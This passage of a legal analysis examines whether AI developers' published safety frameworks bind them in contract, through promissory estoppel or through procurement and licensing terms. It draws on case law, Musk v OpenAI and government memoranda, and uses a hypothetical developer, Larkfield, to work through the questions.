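A developer sued over its framework would almost certainly point out that it had reserved the right to revise it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court considered how far an employer can go in changing a policy that has become part of its employees' contracts.

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that if their jobs disappeared, it would retrain them and move them to other management posts. It said it would maintain this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In October 1991 the company announced that the policy would end the following April, although it did not try to prove that such a change had occurred. Managers who had lost their protection sued.

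The court ruled for the company by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. The majority thought the business-plan condition was too uncertain to fix how long the policy would last. A federal appeals court then applied this ruling in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* decision and held that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

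The majority rejected the managers' argument that Pacific Bell had never promised anything if it could cancel its promise. Drawing on the American treatise writer Arthur Corbin, the majority reasoned that a power to cancel does not make a promise illusory if the power has limits, such as fairness and reasonable notice. Pacific Bell had been bound to follow its policy for as long as the policy lasted, unlike someone who promises to do something only "if I want to when the time arrives" and so has promised nothing.

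Chief Justice Ronald George dissented, pointing out that Pacific Bell had assured its managers that the condition was not intended as an "easy out", and had conceded that it was not claiming to have met the condition. In his view, the majority had made an employer's promise binding only as long as the employer wanted to keep it. He had the better argument about Pacific Bell's wording. The majority's rule is the law in California, but courts in some other states, including Arizona, require employees to agree to such a change.

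*Asmus* suggests that a right to amend would not by itself prevent a safety framework from being a contract, but would let the developer end the promise. Much would depend on the clause. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic accepted some limits on its power to revise. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose changes, its board must approve them, and the company must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date".

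That last requirement lets Anthropic change the policy without advance notice, and it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Pacific Bell gave its managers nearly six months' notice. If an employee had a contractual right to the old pledge, she could argue that *Asmus* entitled her to reasonable notice. Anthropic would reply that it had only ever promised to follow whichever version was in force. English law might favour the company. In *Bateman v Asda* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal let a supermarket change its staff's pay arrangements without their consent because it had reserved the right to revise its handbook.

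People who have not yet accepted an offer are in a weaker position than those who have, because the person who made it can usually still withdraw it. In *Shuey v United States* (1875), the US Supreme Court held that the government had withdrawn a published reward by giving the withdrawal the same publicity as the offer, even though the man claiming the reward had not heard of the withdrawal. A developer that published its framework online and later replaces it there has therefore probably withdrawn any offer in the old version to future customers and recruits.

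Larkfield released its model in September without first amending its framework. If the engineer who stayed could show that the pledge had become part of her contract, a power to revise the pledge would not excuse the release. Pacific Bell likewise could not have ignored its policy while it was still in force. But if Larkfield had announced in March that it would drop the pledge in August, she would probably have had no claim.

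## Does relying on a pledge make it binding?

Larkfield's engineer may be unable to show that the safety pledge was part of her contract, but she turned down another job because of it. If she lost money as a result, she could turn to promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court may hold someone to a promise that another person reasonably relied on, even without consideration. An American court could compensate her on that basis, but an English court could not. An Australian court could, though its conditions would be harder for her to meet.

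### How the answer differs between countries

Nineteenth-century American judges gave reliance little weight. Holmes wrote in 1884 that it would "cut up the doctrine of consideration by the roots" if people could make a gratuitous promise binding by acting on it. But *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties* (Metzger and Phillips, 1988) recounts how courts were already protecting people who had relied on certain kinds of promise, such as pensions, gifts of land and donations to charity. In 1932 the American Law Institute turned those cases into a general rule, section 90 of its first Restatement. The legal scholar Grant Gilmore called that section and the Restatement's definition of consideration "matter and anti-matter", meaning that they contradicted each other.

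Under the current version of section 90, published in 1981, a claimant has to show four things:

1. The defendant made a promise.
2. The defendant should reasonably have expected the promise to lead the promisee, or a third person, to do something or refrain from doing something.
3. The promise had that effect.
4. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

The court may then limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a successful claimant may get less than the promise was worth. States add their own conditions. California's courts require a clear and unambiguous promise, and Delaware's require clear and convincing evidence.

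Promissory estoppel can help someone who never had a contract. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain promised Joseph Hoffman a franchise. He and his wife sold their bakery and a grocery store and moved to the town where the new shop would be, but the deal collapsed before the parties agreed on its essential terms. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the chain liable, because a promise can support an estoppel claim without being complete enough to count as an offer. The court also said that such a claim is not equivalent to a claim for breach of contract, and it did not allow the couple to recover lost profits.

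English law protects reliance mainly by giving people a defence. In *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats because the war had left many of them empty. Mr Justice Denning said that the landlord could not later demand the full rent for that period. Four years later, the wife in *Combe v Combe* tried to use the same principle to claim the £100 a year that her husband had promised her. She won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal. Denning, one of the appeal judges, said that consideration was "too firmly fixed to be overthrown by a side-wind" and that his principle did not create new causes of action.

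The Court of Appeal kept to that limit in *Baird Textile Holdings v Marks & Spencer* (2001). Marks & Spencer had abruptly ended a thirty-year relationship with Baird, a clothing supplier. The court found the alleged contract too uncertain to enforce and held that Baird could not use estoppel in its place. English law does let people bring claims based on assurances about property, usually land. In *Thorner v Major* (2009), a man who had worked unpaid on a relative's farm for decades won the farm on such a claim. Safety pledges fall outside this exception because they do not offer anyone an interest in property.

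Estoppel could still provide a defence in an English dispute about AI safety. Suppose Larkfield's terms of use forbid customers from probing its models for dangerous answers, but its framework promises not to enforce that ban against anyone testing in good faith. A researcher in London runs such tests, and Larkfield sues her for breaking the terms. She could rely on the promise as a defence, but she could not use Larkfield's other promises to bring a claim.

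Australia's High Court went further in *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988). Waltons, a retailer, was negotiating to lease a building that the Mahers would construct to its specifications. Its solicitors led the Mahers to believe that the exchange of documents was a formality, so the Mahers demolished the old building and started on the new one. Waltons had begun to have doubts but stayed silent, even after it learned of the demolition, and withdrew when the new building was about 40 per cent complete. The court held that Waltons could not deny it was bound, and the Mahers received damages.

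A reader of Larkfield's framework would struggle to bring a similar claim. Under Justice Brennan's influential account in *Waltons*, the claimant must have assumed that a particular legal relationship existed or would exist, and the defendant must have encouraged that assumption. Someone can trust Larkfield to keep its word without assuming that the law requires it to. Vague assurances are even weaker grounds for a claim. In *Crown Melbourne v Cosmopolitan Hotel* (2016), restaurant tenants spent heavily on refurbishment after their landlord said they would be "looked after at renewal time", and the High Court refused to treat those words as a promise of a new lease.

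### Three people who relied on Larkfield

Suppose the rival company had offered Larkfield's engineer $60,000 a year more than she earned, and she told its recruiter by email that she was staying because of the January pledge. Suppose also that the hospital had told Larkfield's sales staff that its ethics committee would approve only a developer that had made such a promise, and then spent $2 million connecting the model to its records. A San Francisco resident who had planned to campaign for a state law on biological risks read the framework and decided the campaign was unnecessary. All three complain after the September release, and California law applies.

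Each of them can point to a clear promise that was still in force when Larkfield released the model. People relying on real frameworks would often have more trouble, because the wording is vaguer and developers reserve the right to revise it, so readers have notice that a promise may not last.

Larkfield should also have expected the hospital to rely on the pledge, since the hospital had told Larkfield's sales staff about the committee's condition. The engineer's case on this point is reasonably good, given Amodei's remark about why many recruits joined Anthropic. The resident's case is much weaker, because a company that publishes a safety pledge probably hopes to reassure the public but doesn't necessarily expect particular people to drop a political campaign.

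The American Law Institute added the words "or a third person" to section 90 in 1981, so the resident might be able to recover without being the promisee. Metzger and Phillips, who studied claims by third persons, warned that the doctrine could become very expansive and needed limits. Even if a court read the words broadly, the resident would have to show that Larkfield should have foreseen what she did.

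The claimants must then prove that they relied on the pledge and that their reliance was reasonable. The engineer's email is strong evidence because she wrote it before any dispute arose. The resident would have to persuade a court that she would otherwise have campaigned. Similar questions could arise over Anthropic's old pledge to pause. Oliver Habryka reports that employees repeatedly told him the policy bound the company. His account would be useful to someone who had taken a job there after hearing the same thing. Anthropic could answer that the published policy had always allowed for revision, and that an employee's personal assurance could not remove the company's power to revise it.

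The hospital's contract with Larkfield may block an estoppel claim, because some American courts refuse to apply promissory estoppel where a contract already governs the matter. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a narrower view of this bar in *Kramer v. Alpine Resort* (1982), which Metzger and Phillips read as allowing an estoppel claim if the contract does not cover the parties' whole business relationship. The hospital could argue that its contract covers access and price but not biological safety. But if the contract contains an entire-agreement clause, Larkfield will argue that no sensible buyer would have relied on a promise outside the contract.

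Finally, the court has to decide what justice requires. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), Toscano resigned from his job because Greene Music had promised him one, and the company then withdrew its promise. A California appeal court held that he could recover the wages he would have earned at his old job. By analogy, the engineer could ask for the extra $60,000 a year, at least for a period. Larkfield would reply that Toscano ended up without either job, whereas she kept hers and received the salary she had agreed to.

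The hospital's best claim is for the money it wasted connecting the model. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a builder that was wrongly denied a public contract recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not the profit it would have made. The resident has lost no money and would probably get nothing. Even if the engineer and the hospital both won, Larkfield could pay them and keep selling the September model.

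### Does a safety pledge resemble a promise to charity?

Under Section 90(2), a charitable subscription, meaning a promise to give to a charity, is binding without proof that anyone relied on it. The same rule covers marriage settlements. If a court treated a safety pledge the same way, the San Francisco resident would not have to prove reliance, which would remove their biggest problems.

The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974). A telephone company had promised a new college $15,000 over three years in a letter, and the college failed before the company paid. The court enforced the promise, reasoning that charities depend on such pledges and the public benefits from them. Courts in other states, including Maryland and Massachusetts, have declined to adopt the rule. In the Massachusetts case, *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying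 man had promised his synagogue $25,000, and the synagogue planned to spend it on turning a storage room into a library named after him. The court held that his estate did not have to pay.

English law has no such exception. In *Re Hudson* (1885), a man promised a church body £20,000 to pay off its chapels' debts but died after paying £12,000. His estate did not owe the rest, even though the church had taken on commitments because of his promise.

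A safety pledge resembles a charitable subscription in that the company makes it publicly, often alongside others, and says it is meant to benefit people who pay nothing for it. But a subscription is a promise to give money or property to a particular charity, which can sue for a definite amount. Larkfield promised to restrict its own business and did not name a recipient. It was also selling a product and hoped the pledge would make customers trust it. A court would have to extend the rule considerably to cover that promise, and few American courts have accepted the rule even for ordinary donations. If Larkfield had promised a university $10 million for research on biological filters, the university could invoke the rule in a state that follows it.

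### Public promises about patents

Patent owners' pledges look more like safety frameworks. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and some companies publicly promise to limit their use of that power. In 2005 IBM said it would not assert 500 of its patents against developers of open-source software. In 2014 Tesla promised not to bring patent lawsuits against anyone using its technology "in good faith". Like AI developers, these companies made promises to strangers who had paid them nothing.

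In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), the American law professor Jorge Contreras proposed that courts should presume that the market as a whole relied on such pledges. Promissory estoppel seems a natural fit for enforcing them, but it requires proof of reliance, which a manufacturer cannot provide if it did not know of a particular pledge when it designed its product.

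Contreras borrowed his presumption of reliance from American securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed investors to sue over a company's false statements without each proving that they had read them. The court reasoned that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so people who buy or sell at that price indirectly rely on the company's statements. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statements did not affect the price. Contreras argued that a public patent pledge similarly influences what manufacturers across an industry build, even those that have never read it. No court appears to have adopted his presumption.

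Courts have enforced many promises that patent owners made to standards bodies, which write common technical rules for things like Wi-Fi and mobile networks. A patent is "essential" to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Once an industry has committed to a standard, the owner of an essential patent could demand very high fees, so standards bodies ask owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

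In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, Motorola had made promises of this kind about patents on Wi-Fi and video compression. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products such as the Xbox console. Microsoft sued in Seattle, arguing that Motorola had broken its promises by asking for so much. The judge held that the promises were contracts with the standards bodies and that Microsoft could enforce them as an intended beneficiary. He calculated a reasonable royalty of about half a cent per unit for the video patents and about three and a half cents per Xbox for the Wi-Fi patents. A jury then awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 2015. The case is weaker authority on whether the promises were contracts, because Motorola had conceded in an earlier appeal that Microsoft could enforce its promise about the video patents.

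In the English case *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, Unwired Planet sued Huawei for using its mobile-network patents without a licence. The patents were covered by a promise to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Under ETSI's rules, French law governed that promise. Under the French doctrine of *stipulation pour autrui*, a third party can enforce a promise made for its benefit. French law also does not require consideration, so Huawei did not have to show that anyone had given something in exchange for the promise, as it might have had to under English law.

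The promise entitled Huawei to a licence on fair terms, and the trial judge set those terms. But he also held that if Huawei refused the worldwide licence, it would have to stop selling infringing equipment in the United Kingdom. The UK Supreme Court upheld his approach in 2020.

Safety pledges differ from these promises in who usually has to sue, and that matters legally. A patent owner who makes a pledge agrees not to use a right against others, so a manufacturer usually needs the pledge only as a defence when the owner sues. Even an English court could allow that defence. Larkfield can release its model without suing the San Francisco resident, so she would have to bring the claim herself.

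Manufacturers also spend large sums on factories and designs that depend on access to a patent, which makes a presumption of reliance plausible. Few people invest in anything that depends on Larkfield holding back a model. A health agency that cut its budget for disease outbreaks because developers had promised to filter their models would be an exception. The rest of the public has no obvious equivalent of the share price in *Basic* through which it could have relied on the pledge.

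The standards cases also depend on an institution. Motorola made its promises to organisations that were deciding which technology to include in their standards, and inclusion can make a patent far more valuable. Larkfield published its framework on its own and received no such advantage. The comparison with ETSI would be much closer if the 2026 accord's signatories used their regular meetings to set up a body that admitted only developers who gave it a written safety undertaking. A judge would still find it harder to decide whether a model was safe enough to release than to calculate a royalty, which can be compared with those in other patent licences.

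### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI is the closest an American court has come to deciding whether an AI developer's assurances bind it, though the case mostly concerned the company's non-profit status. In June 2015, Sam Altman described to Musk a plan for an organisation that would develop AI "for the good of the world", in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." That December, they founded OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

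In September 2017, while his co-founders were considering a for-profit arm, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", according to the emails listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Taken literally, his reply describes his feelings, though he was responding to a demand for a commitment.

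Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court's 2025 order puts the total at more than $44 million. OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and moved nearly all of its staff and intellectual property into it. Microsoft then invested billions of dollars.

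Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. In his *Complaint* (2024), he alleged breach of a "Founding Agreement" and, separately, promissory estoppel. He said he had contributed money and time because the defendants repeatedly promised him that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and make its technology open-source, subject to safety concerns. He asked the court to enforce those promises or at least order repayment. He withdrew the case that June, before any ruling on the estoppel claim, and sued in federal court in August.

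| Claim against OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| Promissory estoppel | Withdrawn with the state case in June 2024 |
| Express contract | Dismissed in May 2025 |
| False advertising under California law | Dismissed in May 2025 |
| Implied contract | Survived in May 2025; Musk gave it up that October |
| Fraud | Cleared for trial in January 2026; Musk dropped it in April |
| Breach of charitable trust | Tried in 2026; dismissed as too late |
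| Unjust enrichment | Tried in 2026; dismissed as too late |

The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She noted that, apart from the emails, no contract or document set conditions on the gifts, and she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk would show that he had created a charitable trust. Two months later, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) held that the emails were not an express contract but allowed Musk to argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. He had alleged enough to continue but had not proved a contract. In October he had to choose between the implied contract claim and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment, a claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

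She dismissed the false-advertising claim because Musk could not show that he had relied on OpenAI's public statements, and this reasoning is the part of the case most relevant to published safety pledges. OpenAI announced on its website in December 2015 that it would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But by Musk's own account, he had agreed to fund the project that June and had helped write the announcement. His remaining claims depended largely on private assurances, which readers of a safety framework do not normally have.

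The parties also disputed whether Musk had relied on the private assurances. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. But he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. Brockman had written in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed its form three months later "then it was a lie". In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers decided that a jury should hear this evidence and the claim for breach of charitable trust.

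A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. The recipient must use the property for that purpose, even if the donor got nothing in return. Musk said he gave OpenAI money on the conditions that it stay a non-profit and be open-source. OpenAI said he had simply given to its general funds. The judge held that a donor could sue to enforce such a trust and that the factual dispute needed a trial. That theory might help someone who had donated to a non-profit developer for safety work, but it would not help Larkfield's customers, who bought a service, or the resident, who gave nothing.

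Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). The jury in Oakland heard three weeks of evidence and on 18 May 2026 took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken one. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

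Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested Musk might have difficulty winning. A successful appeal on timing alone would not establish that the assurances were binding.

The deadlines for suing could matter to anyone who relies on a safety pledge. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI set out to prove that any harm had occurred before 5 August 2021 for one claim and 5 August 2022 for another, three and two years before Musk filed the federal case. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have discovered the full extent of it until 2023. A person who had relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause could hardly make that argument, because the company announced in February 2026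 that it was dropping the pledge.

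## How could a procurement or licensing deal make a safety pledge enforceable?

A buyer that negotiates with Larkfield before signing can make the safety pledge a term of the purchase. The buyer pays for access to a model, and in return Larkfield promises to provide that access and to follow its framework. The payment is consideration for both promises, so the buyer does not have to prove that it relied on the company's website or look for something the company received in the past.

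The relevant contract rules are well settled, and businesses routinely put promises about conduct into supply agreements. But no court appears to have enforced a developer's safety framework through such an agreement, so how a judge would read one remains debatable.

### One price for several promises

A deal of this kind takes four steps:

1. The buyer asks for the safety promise as part of the deal.
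2. The developer offers access to its model and the safety promise together, at a stated price.
3. The buyer accepts, usually by signing, and promises to pay.
4. Each side now owes the other what it promised, even if no money has changed hands, because one promise can be consideration for another.

The buyer does not have to pay extra for the pledge or say which part of the price covers it, because in American and English law one payment can support several promises. Larkfield could not escape the pledge by showing that it would have charged the same price without the pledge.

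Governments often buy AI through another company. US defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude Gov models through partner platforms, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Such a buyer may have no contract with the developer, but the English case *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951) suggests a way to hold the developer to a promise anyway. A paint manufacturer told the owners of a pier that its paint would last at least seven years. The owners instructed their contractors to buy the paint, and it lasted about three months. The judge held the manufacturer to its promise, even though the owners had bought nothing from it, because they had caused their contractors to place the order. A ministry could similarly tell Larkfield, "If you promise us that you will follow your framework, we will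 have our contractor use your model."

### When the developer receives the licence

A contractual licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Developers usually grant licences to their customers, but they also need licences themselves. For example, Larkfield may want to train on a hospital system's medical records or use a university's publicly funded supercomputer. The public body gives permission, and Larkfield's safety promise can be some or all of the consideration it gives in return. Even if Larkfield already owed the same promise to another customer, the promise could still count as consideration under *Pao On*'s rule on duties owed to third parties.

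This arrangement has an advantage over a sale because an owner of data or computing power contributes to a new model and has an obvious reason to ask what will happen to it, whereas a customer mainly cares about the model it uses. The owner should attach the promise to the new model, not just to the period of access, because once Larkfield has finished training, it will no longer need the supercomputer and a threat to cut off access will not deter it.

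A data owner might also try to make Larkfield's permission to use the data conditional on keeping the promise. In *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of a free licence for model-railway software, such as crediting its authors, were conditions of the permission. A company that ignored them could therefore be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract. But in *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that players who used a forbidden bot in *World of Warcraft* had not infringed copyright, because the ban on bots did not concern copying. A ban on releasing unfiltered models looks more like the ban on bots, so the data owner would probably have to rely on contract law.

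A regulator's permit is also called a licence, but its force comes from statute, not contract. In *Pfizer v Ministry of Health* (1965), patients had paid two shillings for medicines from National Health Service hospitals. The House of Lords held that this was not a sale, because the patients had a statutory right to the medicines and the hospitals had a duty to supply them. Likewise, if Parliament required every developer to get a permit before releasing a model, the regulator would be carrying out its statutory duties, not making a contract. It could impose conditions on developers that had never promised anything, and the statute would set the penalties. By contrast, a ministry that licenses data to Larkfield has only the rights it negotiated, which it can't enforce against other developers.

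### Why mentioning the framework may not be enough

A contract can adopt the terms of another document without repeating them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. English and American courts allow this, but the parties must identify the document and show that they intend its terms to bind them. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v United States* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a government contract did not incorporate a letter merely by mentioning it. The contract's language had to leave no reasonable doubt about which document the parties meant or whether they were incorporating it.

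Suppose an agreement with Larkfield states, "The supplier has published a safety framework." That sentence stays true even if Larkfield ignores the framework. "The supplier's approach to safety is described in its framework" is little better, because it doesn't oblige Larkfield to follow the framework either. A buyer would be much better protected by "Larkfield shall comply with its framework dated 15 January, which is attached as Schedule 4."

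A contract that requires a company to follow its safety framework does not make the framework's wording any stricter. If the framework says the company "may" use a safeguard, the company still has a choice. Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments", and a customer that incorporated the whole policy into a contract would incorporate that phrase too. The buyer's lawyers should therefore select the sentences that matter and restate them as obligations owed to the buyer.

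They also need to settle which version applies. In *Smith v South Wales Switchgear* (1978), a purchase order referred to the buyer's general conditions, "obtainable on request", and the buyer had issued more than one edition. The House of Lords held that the order meant the edition in force at the time. A buyer can avoid this argument by stating the date of the framework and attaching a copy. If it accepts the framework "as updated from time to time", it agrees to changes it has not seen.

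A policy incorporated into a contract can remain binding after the organisation that wrote it changes the policy, as the Californian case *Shaw v Regents of the University of California* (1997) shows. Douglas Shaw, who bred strawberries at the university, had signed an agreement to assign his inventions to it. The agreement referred him to the university's patent policy, which then gave inventors half of the net royalties. The university later tried to apply a less generous policy to him. The court held that Shaw's agreement had incorporated the earlier policy, so the university could not reduce his share without his consent. Similarly, a customer with a well-drafted contract that incorporates a developer's safety framework could object if the developer tried to apply a revised version to that contract, although the developer could still revise the framework for everyone else.

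### Adding a pledge to an existing contract

A buyer may not think of safety until after it has signed. Suppose a ministry agrees in March to buy access to Larkfield's model, then asks in June for a promise about biological risk, which Larkfield gives in a letter. The ministry already owed the purchase price, so it has given nothing new in return for that promise.

The leading English authority is *Stilk v Myrick* (1809). Two sailors deserted during a voyage to the Baltic, and the captain promised to divide their wages among the rest of the crew if they worked the ship home. The court held that he did not have to pay, because the crew had already agreed to do everything they could in an emergency. The ministry is in the crew's position, since it has only done or promised what its contract already required.

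The ministry could try to rely on *Williams v Roffey*, in which a contractor's promise of extra money to a carpenter was binding because the contractor gained a practical benefit from it. If the ministry had been seriously considering abandoning the project, Larkfield might have gained such a benefit by keeping a customer. But if the ministry had simply threatened to withhold money it owed, Larkfield could reply that the ministry had obtained the promise by improper pressure. Judges also disagree about how far *Roffey* extends, so a careful buyer would not depend on it.

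The ministry would be safer giving something new, such as paying an instalment early, ordering more accounts, or giving up a right to cancel. However, public buyers have less freedom than private ones. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, extending a contract by more than ten per cent of its maximum length (about ten weeks for a two-year contract) is a substantial modification, which generally requires a new competition unless an exception applies.

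American courts began with a similar rule. In *Alaska Packers v Domenico* (1902), fishermen refused to work at a remote cannery unless they received more money, and an appeals court held that the company's promise to pay it was not binding. Section 89 of the Restatement relaxes the rule, so that a change to a contract that neither side has fully performed can be binding without consideration if it is fair and equitable in view of circumstances the parties did not anticipate. In *Angel v Murray* (1974), Rhode Island's highest court took that approach and upheld a city's agreement to pay a refuse collector an extra $10,000 a year because his round had unexpectedly grown by about 400 homes.

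The ministry would have a good argument under section 89 if it had asked for the promise because Larkfield's models had unexpectedly learned to design pathogens, but a weaker one if the danger had been obvious in March. A New York statute makes a signed, written modification binding without consideration. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, also drops the consideration requirement for changes to contracts for the sale of goods, but online access to a model is more like a service.

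### A ministry buys from Larkfield

Now suppose the ministry raises the matter before it signs. It wants Larkfield's model to sort planning applications, and in March it agrees to pay £4 million for a two-year licence. English law governs the agreement. The two sides attach Larkfield's January framework as Schedule 4 and include these terms, given here in outline:

| Term | Outline wording |
|---|---|
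| Dated version | "Larkfield shall comply with Schedule 4 for every model it releases during the licence period. If Schedule 4 conflicts with these terms, these terms prevail." |
| Amendment | "A change to Larkfield's published framework does not change Schedule 4 unless both parties sign a written variation." |
| Audit | "A laboratory chosen by the ministry may inspect Larkfield's test results and filters on five working days' notice." |
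| Notice | "Larkfield shall tell the ministry within 48 hours if a model scores above 50, and at least 30 days before releasing that model." |
| Suspension | "If the laboratory reports that a required filter is missing or ineffective, Larkfield shall withhold or withdraw the model until the laboratory approves the filter." |
| Termination | "The ministry may terminate immediately for any breach of Schedule 4 or of these terms, whether or not the breach affects its own service." |

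The most valuable words in the dated-version clause are "every model it releases", which apply the fixed version of the framework to all of them. If the clause covered only "the services", Larkfield could release its dangerous September model to everyone else without breaking the agreement, because the ministry uses a different one. At a hearing on Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, Judge Gregory Katsas described the risk of focusing on one model, remarking that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The last sentence of the clause stops Larkfield from relying on the right of revision in its own framework.

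The amendment clause protects the ministry if Larkfield announces a weaker framework in June. It also prevents a dispute over whether an official agreed to the change by phone. In *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), a company that rented office space claimed its landlord had agreed orally to let it pay its arrears more slowly. Their contract allowed only signed, written changes, and the UK Supreme Court enforced that restriction.

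Without an audit, the ministry might never learn that the model had scored 70. The laboratory needs direct access to the results, because a company that has decided to ignore a bad score has little reason to report it accurately. The notice clause gives the ministry time before release, when a promise to withhold the model is worth much more than it is afterwards, especially if people can download the model and keep copies.

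The suspension clause takes the decision to stop a model away from Larkfield. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first publish who has the power to stop a model, and then accept contracts that put "the stop in an outsider's hands". It observes that outside evaluators can usually warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It also argues that a power to stop counts for little until someone has used or tested it. The ministry might therefore ask for a rehearsal in which Larkfield withdraws a harmless test version on the laboratory's instruction. Developers would resist this clause more than any other, because a cautious or mistaken laboratory could delay a valuable product. Larkfield might ask for a deadline for the report and a quick appeal to another expert.

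The termination clause gives the ministry a right to end the contract that it would probably lack under the general law. In *Hongkong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki* (1962), a ship on a two-year charter spent months under repair because it was unseaworthy, but the Court of Appeal held that the charterer could not end the contract. A breach of that kind allowed termination only if it deprived the charterer of substantially the whole benefit of the deal. The ministry would probably fail that test, because Larkfield's September release leaves the planning service working perfectly. Labelling the safety promise a "condition", the usual term for a promise whose breach allows the other side to end the contract, would not be enough either. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), a sales agreement made weekly visits to customers a "condition", but the House of Lords did not accept that the parties had meant one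 missed visit to justify ending the agreement. A clause that expressly allows termination for "any breach" of the safety promise would be much clearer.

In September, Larkfield releases the model that scored 70, without a filter and without warning the ministry. This time the elements of a contract are clear. Both sides signed, the ministry promised £4 million, a judge would presume that a business agreement was meant to be binding, and the number 50 is as certain as it was on the website. Larkfield has broken the contract by releasing the model and by failing to give notice. The ministry can end the licence and sue, although it may struggle to prove that it lost any money.

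### What governments have signed so far

Real agreements between governments and developers are much weaker. In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) both state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

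DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) uses almost identical wording but is more detailed. It lasts for 36 months, creates no financial commitments, and will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in future competitions for government work. Google DeepMind also promised to give the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". That promise would be useful in a contract, but the denial of legal effect is as explicit as the honour clause in *Rose and Frank*, and it is in the document both sides signed.

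The memoranda leave room for binding contracts later. Anthropic describes its selection to help build an AI assistant for the GOV.UK website as building on its memorandum. An agreement for a project like that would be a suitable place for a safety promise. The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic, which sets out the parties' "shared understanding and intent".

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The companies let the centre examine models before release, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security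 Reviews* (2026) calls the evaluations voluntary. As in *Edwards v Skyways*, that word alone would not settle whether a company must keep a promise it has made. An exchange of access for test results could easily be a contract, but a promise to allow testing would not by itself oblige a company to withhold a model that failed.

The renegotiation shows that a clause requiring both sides' consent to changes gives no protection when both want the change. The public may not learn what the parties agreed. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

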